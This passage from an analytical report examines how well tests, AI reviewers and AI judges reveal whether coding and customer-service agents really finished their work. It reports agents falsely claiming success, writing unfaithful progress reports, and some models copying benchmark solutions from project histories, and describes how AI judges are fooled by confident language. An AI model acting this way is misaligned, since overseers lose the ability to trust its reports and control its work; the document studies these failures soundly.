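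More recent models do better but still have the problem. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten agents extend software features through two to ten successive stages, again on their own code and without feedback between stages. The agents passed 62.7% of first stages, but only 28.5% of the complete features worked at the end. The strongest agent, based on Claude Opus 5.5, passed 83.6% of first stages, and 49.3% of its complete features worked.

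This drop isn't good evidence that faults spread. The features had 3.6 stages on average, and an agent with an independent 62.7% chance of passing each stage would pass three in a row only 25% of the time. The same caution applies to *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), where each task has 5 to 15 dependent steps and the best model completes 18.5% of tasks. With an average of about eight steps, a success rate of roughly 82% per step would produce a similar figure even if faults didn't spread.

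A better test is whether failure at one stage predicts failure at the next. In FeatureArc, agents that had passed the previous stage passed the tests for the next stage's new behavior 70.2% of the time, compared with 22.6% for agents that had failed it. Some of this difference exists because hard features are hard at every stage. But Wang, Wu and colleagues examined the later stages that failed and found a defect inherited from an earlier stage in 72.9% of them. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error.

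The kind of damage differed between the two benchmarks. In SWE-Milestone, agents mostly broke things that had worked. In FeatureArc, that happened with only 3.3% of the features whose new behavior worked, and the usual problem was a part that had never worked properly. Newer models and shorter sequences may explain the difference.

Agents may miss faults in work they inherit because they don't look for them. *SWE-Residual* (2026) tested five frontier agents on 198 pieces of flawed work left by other agents. The agents that failed tended to rely on the inherited work to determine what remained to be done, instead of checking it against the original request.

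Fast production is riskier than the table suggests because hidden faults lead to more faults in later tasks, and the fast team has more hidden faults at the same reported progress. A rough illustration can use FeatureArc's two pass rates as the quality of work built on a sound task and on a faulty one, and assume that each new task builds on one earlier task marked as done. When the slow team with a ten-week discovery time reports 90% progress, 15% of its "done" tasks are faulty, so the quality of the next task is about 0.63. For the fast team, 26% are faulty and the quality is about 0.58.

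### Agents can also find faults faster

The argument so far assumes that agents speed up production but leave discovery to people. Agents can also run tests, review code and try out a product, all within minutes of another agent finishing its work. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can serve every goal of code review faster and more cheaply than people. It calls human review of AI-written code a dead end, because each gain in production lengthens the queue until review becomes a formality. On this view, teams should stop depending on human reviewers, whose capacity is limited.

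An AI reviewer can help even if it misses many faults. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), review agents identified the planted bug in 56.2% of runs, and the best model did so in 75%. If an AI reviewer immediately checks every task of the fast team and catches 56.2% of the faults, while the rest stay hidden for ten weeks on average as before, real progress is 78% instead of 66% when reported progress is 90%. That 12-point gap is slightly smaller than the slow team's gap without a reviewer, and real progress reaches 95% in week 16 instead of week 28. A reviewer that caught 75% of the faults would reduce the gap to seven points.

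So agents can shrink the gap as well as widen it. In this calculation, though, the faults that the AI reviewer misses are no harder to find later than any others. In practice they may well be harder to find, particularly if the reviewer misunderstands the task in the same way as the agent that did it. Developers also disagree about the effects of automatic review. In Agarwal and colleagues' theory, it increases the amount of code a team can review, but its effect on the quality and security of that code is one of the few relationships they mark as contested.

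### How much should a team spend on finding faults?

Herbold's October 2026 simulation models production, review and supervision together to find the cheapest combination. It covers two years in one-week steps. Developers and eight kinds of agents write features, introduce bugs, find some of them and repair some of those. Any bug left at a release, found or not, reaches users and costs money. The 432 scenarios combine different levels of developer skill, project speed, bug cost, agent capability and price, and how quickly the code deteriorates. For each scenario, a search program tried 20,000 teams and kept the one with the lowest total cost per feature.

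Escaped bugs were the largest cost, ahead of salaries and agents. On average, the cheapest teams spent 61% of their agent budget finding bugs, through security audits, code review and tests, and 28% writing features. Nearly all of them stopped adding features for two weeks before each release, and most released every four weeks, so most spent about half their time finding and fixing bugs. Two weeks was the longest pause the search allowed, and a longer one might have cost even less.

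Whether agents saved money depended on how capable they were. Herbold compared the cheapest mixed teams with the cheapest teams of people alone, leaving out the fastest projects because no human team could keep up with them:

| Agents | Scenarios in which the mixed team was cheaper | Median cost of the human team, relative to the mixed team |
|---|---|---|
| High capability | 98.8% | 6.13 |
| Medium capability | 87.7% | 3.35 |
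| Low capability | 55.6% | 1.11 |
| Low capability, at ten times the high-capability price | 44.4% | 0.93 |

The most capable agents cost more than three times as much per feature as the low-capability ones, but they made fewer bugs and were cheaper overall. The savings were larger on faster projects. This supports the case for fast production, provided the team also pays for enough fault-finding.

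Herbold didn't observe any of these teams, and several inputs largely determine the results. The most important is the price of an escaped bug. Each major bug that reaches users costs $25,000 in a simple web application, $300,000 in a large company's system and $7 million in a safety-critical one. The first two figures are estimates for an hour of downtime, and many major bugs don't stop the whole system for an hour. These high prices help explain why the cheapest teams spend heavily on finding bugs. Still, even in the web application, escaped bugs cost about as much as writing the features.

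The agents' bug rates come from a coding benchmark, on the assumption that each failed task means one bug in a real project. This gives 0.20 bugs per feature for low-capability agents, 0.05 for medium and 0.03 for high. The simulated senior developers make 0.08, so Herbold's starting assumptions already give the two better kinds of agents fewer bugs than the best people. Herbold calls these estimates optimistic.

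The simulation also overstates the benefit of repeated review. When agents inspect the code again before a release, they have a fresh chance of finding each bug they missed, although a reviewer that has missed a bug once will often miss it again. In the simulation, hidden bugs also don't directly cause new ones in the features that build on them. Deteriorating code raises its agents' bug rate by at most 40%, whereas in FeatureArc the failure rate was about 30% after a passed stage and 77% after a failed one.

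## How well do people judge how much agents have achieved?

Herbold's search program could try 20,000 teams and count every bug that escaped, but a real manager has one project and a status report that may be wrong. In the 1990s, researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School studied how people use such reports by turning Abdel-Hamid and Madnick's model of software projects into a game. At regular intervals, players read a status report and revised their plans or estimates for a simulated project.

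### Managing a project from unreliable reports

Abdel-Hamid, Sengupta and Ronan (1993), in *Software project control*, gave people status reports at several stages of a project and asked them to judge the team's productivity. The answers fit quite well with what psychologists call anchoring and adjustment, in which people start from an earlier estimate and move it cautiously toward the new information. Suppose a plan assumed ten tasks a week, but the team completes six. A manager who lowers the estimate only halfway, to eight, expects the last 120 tasks to take 15 weeks, when they will take 20.

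Some caution about revising an estimate makes sense if reports are unreliable, because one bad month may mean little. But caution also makes a bad initial estimate slower to correct. In *Anchoring-and-Adjustment in Software Project Management* (Costello, 1992), graduate students each managed two simulated projects, one with a low initial productivity estimate and one with a high one. The initial estimates biased their later ones and hurt their results, even though they received new reports throughout.

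The reports may fail to correct a wrong estimate because the estimate changes the project. Costello explains that a manager who overestimates the team's productivity hires fewer people. A smaller team spends less time on training and communication, so its productivity rises toward the estimate, at least until the overworked staff start to leave. A manager who underestimates the team's productivity hires more people, and the extra training and communication lower its productivity toward the estimate. In both cases, the estimate seems correct to the manager. *The impact of unreliable information on the management of software projects* (Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid, 1996) found that players were susceptible to such self-fulfilling prophecies and slow to change course.

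Clearer information did help in one experiment. Baker (1992), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Effects of Software Size Increase*, gave two groups of students a project that grew to 610 tasks. One group had to notice the growth in successive status reports, while the other saw an on-screen message announcing it. Baker concluded that making the growth more visible significantly improved the schedule. The students earned course credit however well they did, so they had less reason than a working manager to study every report.

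### What professional managers did

Swanson (1995), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Decision Processes of Software Managers*, had professionals play the same kind of game. They managed a simulated NASA project whose requirements grew by more than 50%. Every 40 working days they chose the team's size and the share of it assigned to quality assurance, and updated their estimates of cost and duration. Swanson filmed them thinking aloud.

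Ten people took part, but Swanson excluded two who had never managed a software project and one who never realized that the project was growing. The published results cover only the remaining seven, so they make software project managers look slightly more capable than they are.

The status reports included the number of defects found per thousand program instructions, which depends both on how many defects the code contains and on how hard people look for them. Two of the managers saw this figure rise while the team was doing less quality assurance, and both concluded that their quality effort was adequate. Swanson concluded from the same data that the code probably contained more defects, since less checking was finding more of them. A third manager saw the figure fall late in the project and assigned more people to quality assurance, although there were probably just fewer defects left.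 He realized this forty days later and reversed the decision.

In Swanson's accounts of seven managers, only one, who had 23 years of experience, expressed doubt about the reported percentage complete. But he didn't check more as a result. He gave quality assurance 5% of the staff, called it "not my problem", and finished within the original schedule with more than 6,000 defects, three times as many as the next-worst result. That next-worst manager started with 10% of the staff on quality assurance and used almost no additional labor. Anyone who judged the two by their delivery dates would have missed the most important difference, the number of defects.

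The instructions partly explain this, because Swanson had told the managers to minimize cost and schedule overruns and hadn't listed quality as a goal. More checking wasn't always better. Another manager put up to half of the team on quality assurance and spent much more than two colleagues who never exceeded 20%, but ended up with only marginally fewer defects.

Swanson also noticed that several managers interpreted the project's status to fit what they already believed, and so justified earlier decisions instead of questioning them. The study covered only seven people from one scientific facility, so it can't show how common this is, but a much larger series of experiments had similar results. In *The Experience Trap*, Sengupta, Abdel-Hamid and Van Wassenhove (2008) had several hundred project managers play such a game. Their typical player starts with four engineers and concentrates on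 development. Progress is fast at first. Then the project outgrows its estimates, the small team makes mistakes under pressure, and errors that nobody looked for early on begin to appear. The project finishes late, over budget and full of defects.

Most of the players said that such surprises now happened regularly in their real projects, and they rated the game's realism at 4.32 out of 5. Yet they repeated the decisions that led to the surprises. Sengupta and colleagues concluded that the managers hadn't learned much from their real projects. Long delays between a decision and its effects make it hard to connect the two.

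All of these studies compare people's decisions with one model. If that model exaggerates the benefit of early checking, for example, the decisions of a manager who does little of it will look worse than they are. The simulated teams were also made up of people, who take weeks to hire and train. A manager can start more agents in minutes, but still has to interpret ambiguous counts of defects and completed tasks.

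### Developers who thought they were faster

People who use AI tools can also misjudge how much the tools help. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment on this, run at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

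| Change in the time a task takes when AI is allowed | |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 minutes, while the developers thought it had taken about 80. They probably misjudged how long the task would have taken without AI, rather than how long it took with AI, since the measured result came from times they had recorded themselves, and the researchers also had screen recordings. A developer who has just spent 119 minutes on a task and believes AI saved 20% must think it would have taken almost 150 minutes without AI. Nobody sees how long the same task would have taken without AI, so experience doesn't readily correct this belief.

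The slowdown finding is now out of date. It applies to tools from the first half of 2025 and to developers who knew their large, demanding projects unusually well. The misjudgment may have outlasted the slowdown, but the trial can't show whether it did.

### Why METR couldn't repeat the measurement

METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new developers took an estimated 4% less time (confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no change.

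METR considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. If developers hold back the tasks AI helps with most, the remaining tasks make AI look less useful than it is. METR therefore thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, and that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before.

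Other problems are harder to resolve. METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

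The evidence for a larger speedup rests partly on developers' expectations, which the first trial showed can be very wrong. But if the developer who expected a task to take 2 hours with AI instead of 20 had needed five times as long, AI would still have saved about 10 hours, so only a very large error would turn that saving into a slowdown.

### Faster work and more valuable work

Developers who correctly judge how much faster they work with AI may still overestimate how much more they achieve. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

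AI can speed up work by much more than it increases the work's value, because people take on tasks they wouldn't have bothered with before. METR gives the example of an academic who spends 4 hours of the week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If the academic works 40 hours and AI doesn't affect the other 36, the same output would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI. The academic can therefore truthfully report working 3.9 times as fast. But if the website matters little, the week was worth only slightly more than before, even though a manager who counts finished items would see a large improvement.

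METR looked more closely at the seven people who had answered ten or more on at least two of the value questions. It could examine public output from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was somewhat suspicious of two others because their descriptions didn't match what it knew of agents' abilities. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, although METR thought this showed more speed or quantity than value. The last two gave too little information to judge. This check covered only the most extreme answers, so it provides little evidence about the median respondent.

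METR had other reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. Its own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported lower gains in value than any other group. They may have been more realistic, they may have overcorrected, or AI may have helped less with their work. Only about 2% of the people METR cold-emailed responded, and AI enthusiasts may have been more willing to complete the long survey. Two of the value questions should have produced roughly equivalent answers but didn't, which suggests that people find it hard to estimate these gains.

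Still, METR considers gains as large as the survey's median answers plausible, and most respondents were at least moderately consistent. The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR regards this as weak evidence because the choice is hypothetical and the benefits of faster work go mostly to employers.

### Do managers make the same mistake?

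None of these studies asked a manager to judge a project that agents had worked on. METR's survey included 48 founders and managers, but the questions were about their own work. The case that managers overrate agents' progress therefore combines two findings about other situations. Developers in 2025 overrated how much AI sped up their own tasks, and managers in simulations misread the status of projects done by people.

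Developers' errors in judging their own speed can distort a manager's plans. Suppose a manager relied on the estimate in the METR trial and assumed that every task would take 20% less time. A team that used to complete 100 tasks in a quarter would then be expected to complete 125. If tasks actually took 19% longer, it would complete 84.

But a manager also has to judge how many "done" tasks will need redoing, and the trial largely didn't test this judgment. The developers' projects had strict reviews, and Becker and colleagues say that the accepted changes rarely contained mistakes. The tasks were therefore mostly done when the developers said they were, and their error was about how long the work took. A manager can be right about how fast agents work and wrong about how much of the work will last, or the reverse.

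Managers might do worse because they are further from the work, but they can compare several teams and see whether products arrive on time. METR recommends that future surveys ask managers or productivity researchers about their colleagues' work, because it thinks their answers might be more grounded and less biased. This is a reasonable hope, but METR's survey did not test it.

A company could cheaply test how well its managers judge what agents have achieved. Each month, managers would write down what share of a project they think is really done, and the company would compare these estimates with the rework that turned up later. Cooper suggested much the same for ordinary projects.

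### Activity and delivery

Until then, many managers will judge agents by counts of activity, and some of these have grown much faster than delivery. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* cites the company's own finding that developers with AI assistants completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, while their organizations' delivery stayed flat. If both increases describe the same developers, a manager who measured progress by pull requests would have overestimated the growth in finished tasks almost fivefold. Faros sells software for measuring engineering teams, so it benefits when companies distrust simpler counts.

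CircleCI, which runs automated tests and builds for software teams, found a similar difference. Developers usually work on a feature branch, a separate line of development, and then merge their changes into the main branch, from which the product is released. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) reports that the median team's activity rose 15% in a year on feature branches but fell 7% on the main branch. Even among the top 10% of teams, activity grew by almost 50% on feature branches but hardly changed on the main branch.

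Results had improved slightly by the second quarter. In CircleCI's update of the report, the median team's feature-branch activity was 7.7% higher than a year earlier, and its main-branch activity was flat. The 20 organizations with the most main-branch activity had increased it by 72%, so extra code can reach the main branch. But CircleCI chose these 20 for their high activity, so they are a poor guide to what an ordinary team can expect.

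CircleCI has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it sells ways to check code faster and the update introduces one of its new products as a remedy. The technology consultancy Thoughtworks also sponsored the original report. The data cover more than 28 million automated runs, but Bowley points out in *More code, less delivery* that these are runs of a testing and building process, not releases or features. A run on the main branch can also fail, as nearly one in four did in the second quarter of 2026. If teams merge fewer but larger changes, the number of runs could stay flat while the amount of delivered code increases.

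Survey data give a more favorable view of delivery. *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a report from Google's DORA research group, found that AI adoption was associated with higher throughput, meaning that teams got changes to users faster or more often. The relationship had been negative a year earlier, according to the analyst firm RedMonk (2025). But AI adoption was still associated with more instability, meaning more releases that fail or need urgent repair.

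Google sells AI coding tools, so one might discount the finding of higher throughput more than the finding of lower stability. Both come from a survey of nearly 5,000 people, who may misjudge their teams just as METR's developers misjudged themselves. But enthusiasm for AI alone would have given them no reason to report less stable releases. Faster delivery with more failures is also what one would expect if teams produce changes faster than they find the faults in them.

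How much instability has grown is much less clear. The blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026) cites a 2026 DORA report as showing that incidents per pull request rose 242% and monthly incidents nearly 60%. If both figures described the same teams over the same period, the number of pull requests would have fallen by more than half, which is hard to reconcile with the faster output described in the same post. The figures probably cover different teams or use different definitions, so neither is reliable as a general estimate.

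The same post mentions a more modest figure, from a model in which the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI. If a team also doubled its output from 100 changes a month to 200, it would have 12 failures instead of 5, but 188 successful changes instead of 95. Users and support staff might think quality had collapsed, even though the team was delivering nearly twice as much working software.

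### Evidence that real output has grown

Some of what agents appear to achieve is real. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked at the public code of OpenAI's Codex. It asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce each merged pull request without AI, and used the middle estimate. It then added up the hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked on the project:

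| Quarter | Days of work by individual contributors | Worth 12 hours or more | Worth 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

No one can do 24 hours of unassisted work in an ordinary working day, so the last column is hard to explain without AI. The 2.0% at the start represents only two days of work, so the second half of 2025 is a more reliable baseline. It had about nine such days out of 1,000, compared with about 69 out of 844 in the second quarter of 2026.

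These are rough estimates. For the median pull request, the highest of the three models' answers was 2.5 times the lowest. If the true figure was half the middle estimate, a "24-hour" day contained 12 hours of work, which a determined engineer could do unaided. A constant error wouldn't explain the growth over time, but a change in the code might. If agents write longer code for the same function, the models could estimate more hours for it, although Epoch AI told them to judge difficulty and not just size. The hours also count toward the day a contributor recorded the change, so several days of work may sometimes appear as one.

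Epoch AI treats the figures as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or chosen simpler designs. The contributors work on a coding agent and probably use it unusually well, so other companies may see smaller gains.

For a manager, merged code is much better evidence than an agent's statement that it has finished, because the project has accepted the change. But adding up the hours that merged changes are worth doesn't account for what happens to the code afterward. If an engineer merges a feature worth 30 hours and later merges a 10-hour fix for it, the total rises to 40 hours because the rework counts as additional output.

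## Can tests and AI reviewers show that work is finished?

Projects usually check an agent's code before merging it. When agents produce more than people can read, a test suite or an AI reviewer often does most of the checking. Faulty work that passes becomes undiscovered rework, and managers have less reason to look again at a task that has passed.

### Would a project accept code that passes the tests?

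In March 2026, METR reported on how often code that passes a benchmark's tests would also satisfy a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests that AI agents had written for scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to solve problems from SWE-bench Verified. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an agent had written each change, but it did say that the changes had passed automated tests. It also asked them not to object if a change came without new tests.

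Even after an adjustment for their strictness, the maintainers would have declined to merge about half of the changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human developers that the projects had merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

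A rejection doesn't prove that code is faulty, since the maintainers turned down almost a third of the human changes. But most of the rejected AI changes weren't close to acceptable. METR also asked how close each change was to being acceptable, and counted those more than 80% of the way there. About 85% of the human changes met this lower standard, but the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

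Maintainers rejected changes that didn't solve the problem or had bugs, broke other code, or were poorly written, for example by being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. The reasons shifted as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed the tests without doing their main job. Claude Opus 4 was accepted only slightly more often than 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its changes passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Poorly written code may only need tidying up, but when a change breaks other code, someone has to fix parts of the project that worked before.

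METR warns against concluding that agents can't write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt at each problem, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. Agents might have fixed many of the rejected changes if they had seen the maintainers' comments. A manager's only mistake would be to count the first version as finished.

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was more than a year old by December 2026. Current agents are much better, so "about half" is probably too pessimistic for them. But the original human fixes changed only about 17 lines on average, and a larger change gives an agent more chances to break something that the tests don't cover.

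### When the tests are wrong

OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 for a different reason. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated, meaning that problems or solutions had entered models' training data. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, whose tasks are longer and more realistic, but withdrew the recommendation that July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken.

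An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks from the 731 in the public part of the benchmark. AI agents that could run the tests and study each project's code then investigated these tasks several times, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks. In a separate review, five experienced engineers examined each of the 286 tasks and found 249 broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so there may be more broken tasks among them.

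OpenAI found four main problems:

- The tests insist on details that the task doesn't mention, so they reject correct work.
- The instructions leave out requirements that the tests enforce.
- The instructions point to the wrong behavior or contradict the tests.
- The tests check too little of the requested feature, so they accept incomplete work.

The first three problems make an agent's work look worse than it is, and the fourth makes it look better. These errors don't cancel out for a manager, because somebody will probably ask why sound work failed its tests, but nobody investigates incomplete work that passes. The engineers considered the fourth problem the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI investigators' review.

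The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of those passes may come from tests that check too little. In other cases, the model may have guessed a requirement missing from the instructions or found the original solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

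OpenAI's own models are scored on this benchmark, so the company benefits if people blame failures on the benchmark. But it also reported the tests that make its models look better than they are. Its explanation also applies to many ordinary test suites. Developers often write tests to check one change they have discussed with colleagues, and don't try to cover every acceptable solution.

A company's agents may write the tests as well as the code. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) compared how often an agent's own tests and those of a separate AI verifier, which started in a fresh context, found 46 planted faults over several runs. Separating the two jobs helped, but made no difference for most faults. The verifier found 11 more often, the building agent found one more often, and they tied on the other 34. On small programming problems with precise specifications, the building agent's own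 tests were already reliable.

### How many faults do AI reviewers find?

An AI reviewer can look for faults that no test covers. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* tested such reviewers on old changes from real projects, each with a bug that people had found and fixed. When only each reviewer's top five comments counted, Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs in 1,000 changes from public projects. Opus 4.6, the best model five months earlier, found 47.7%.

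Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging, but only 64.2% of those they had missed. The second figure is more relevant to undiscovered rework. Suppose 30 out of 100 changes are faulty, and a reviewer catches 64% of them and raises no false alarms. It would approve 81 changes, about 11 of them faulty. A manager could trust an approved change more than an unreviewed one, but roughly one in seven approved changes would still need rework.

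Scores dropped by up to 25.5% on changes from one large company's private code. A reviewer could spot many of the bugs in those changes only by understanding other parts of the project. Public code may also have been in the models' training data, while the private code could not have been.

The reviewers mostly read and searched the code. Opus 5 ran code in fewer than one in ten of its turns. Some reviewers also trusted misleading code comments or descriptions of the change. An agent's inaccurate description of its own change could mislead the AI reviewer as well as the manager.

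Older or simpler reviewers can be much worse. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested eight setups based on four models, the strongest being GPT-5.2, as well as Google's Gemini Code Assist. Even the best setups found about a third of the known defects. Half of the setups made just one pass over the changed code, while the reviewers in the other benchmark could explore the whole project and run it. Gemini Code Assist found 8.1% of the defects, although the AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A team could therefore be pleased with a reviewer's comments without realizing how many defects it misses.

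Both benchmarks test for one known bug per change, so neither measures how many of a change's faults a reviewer finds. They also use only bugs that somebody eventually discovered, and bugs that are still hidden may be harder for agents to find.

### AI judges that trust confident agents

Agents also do work that produces no code to review, such as cancelling orders and issuing refunds. A company might ask an AI judge to read the transcript and decide whether the agent completed the task. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested this on tasks whose outcome could be checked in a database. Advani calls it a false success when an agent says it has completed a task but the database shows it hasn't.

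Most of the data came from 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by eight models on the tau2-bench benchmark. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent could change the records. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also check the state of things independently. The rest of the data came from AppWorld, where agents manage personal apps for shopping, payments and music, and can report "success" or "fail" at the end.

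| Tasks | False successes, as a share of failures | Share of success claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 45% | about 11% |
| Retail | 48% | about 12% |
| Telecom | 3% | about 0.4% |
| AppWorld | 75.8% | about 71% |

The last column, calculated from the published counts, is more useful to a manager. For the customer-service tasks, the calculation rests on the assumption that agents claimed success whenever they succeeded. The AppWorld agents did badly partly because they used models from around 2024, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, which failed most of these tasks. The AppWorld figures leave out agents that stopped without reporting a status and two agent designs that never reported failure.

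The telecom figure may be low because independent checks discourage false claims. But telecom was the only set of tasks with such a check, and it differed from the rest in other ways. Advani therefore treats this explanation as a hypothesis.

Advani then gave 295 of the customer-service conversations to five AI judges and asked them whether the agent had completed the task. AUROC measures their performance. It is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher "failed" score than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5.

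No judge scored above 0.65 with any prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, at 0.64, when Advani removed the agent's final message. It scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, including the actions the agent was supposed to take.

Confident language misled the judges. Three of them gave a conversation a lower "failed" score when the agent made confident claims than when it admitted a problem, regardless of the actual outcome. The difference was 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. But confident language can't be the only reason for the judges' errors, because removing the final message improved Sonnet 4.5's score as a judge only from 0.58 to 0.64.

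Simple classifiers did better. They only count words and pairs of words, and learn from labeled examples which ones tend to appear in false successes. On tasks that weren't in the training data, they scored about 0.83. If a person checked the 10% of conversations that the classifier rated most suspicious, they would catch 72% of the false successes. They would catch 13% using the best AI judge's ratings, and 10% by choosing conversations at random.

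Half of the conversations the classifier flagged were false alarms, so it can help a company choose which conversations to check, but it can't replace checking them. It also learns how agents talk in a particular setting, so its score fell to just under 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. A simpler classifier recovered most of that loss with 50 to 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new setting.

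The AppWorld results are weaker evidence against AI judges than they seem. The best judge scored 0.54 and the classifiers up to 0.95, but every run in that comparison had failed. The score measures how well a judge separates agents that falsely claimed success from agents that admitted failure. A judge that correctly recognized every run as a failure, with equal confidence, would score 0.5.

The judges were also fairly old, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), AI judges were much more accurate at assessing agents that operate phone apps. On four benchmarks, judges chosen for their results on other benchmarks were right 86% to 92% of the time. But accuracy can be high simply because most tasks succeed. A judge that always answered "completed" would have been right on 82% of the conversations in tau2-bench. The phone judges could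 also mark a successful task as failed, for example when the change wasn't visible on the screen.

### Checking a report one claim at a time

Yang and colleagues had better results with a narrower question, whether a report matches the transcript of the work that preceded it. They developed FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to pick out each checkable claim in the report, look for the relevant record in the transcript, and label the claim faithful or unfaithful, with the evidence and a reason. The categories from their study of false claims in everyday work reports guide it toward common problems, such as a test result from a different version of the program.

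One report described a list with "infinite scroll", for example, but the code loaded more items only when someone clicked a button. FaithDetector caught this, but GPT-6 Astra missed it when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

They compared the two methods on 2,356 claims from 409 reports:

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
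| Share of unfaithful claims found (recall) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). FaithDetector's F1 is 88.91% for unfaithful claims and 97.21% for faithful ones. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, so the more numerous faithful claims don't dominate the score.

FaithDetector still misses about 13% of unfaithful claims, and about 9% of its alarms are wrong. In one false alarm, an agent had said that an installation command created a file. The command normally does create it, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had checked afterwards that the file existed. Yang and colleagues scored FaithDetector against labels they had created themselves, and they acknowledge that the detector and the labels may share errors. They also left out claims that the available records couldn't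 settle, and such claims would be a problem for any detector in practice.

These results are compatible with Advani's because the judges in the two studies assessed different things. Advani's judges assessed whether the task had succeeded, which can depend on facts that aren't in the transcript. FaithDetector only checks whether the transcript supports the agent's report. If an airline agent cancels a booking against the airline's rules and then reports the cancellation, the report is faithful but the task has failed. An agent can also fix a bug properly but report the wrong number of changed files.

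The different questions probably don't explain the whole difference in results. Even when Advani's judges had the task specification, they did little better than guessing. FaithDetector also used a much newer model and examined claims separately instead of giving one overall verdict. Its checklist may have helped too, though GPT-6 Astra found about 60% of the unfaithful claims with just a simple request. Trying FaithDetector's method on Advani's conversations would show how much each difference matters.

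FaithDetector is most useful to managers for catching overclaims. Like any comparison of a report with a transcript, it can't prove that the work is finished.

### A browser that didn't compile

A project at Cursor, which makes a code editor, shows that different checks can lead to different conclusions about the same work. In January 2026, Cursor engineer Wilson Lin described in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* how hundreds of agents had spent close to a week building a web browser. They had written more than a million lines of code, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Lin wrote that new agents could still make "meaningful progress" despite the size of the code.

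Lin didn't say whether other people could run the browser. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote in a widely shared post that the browser "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

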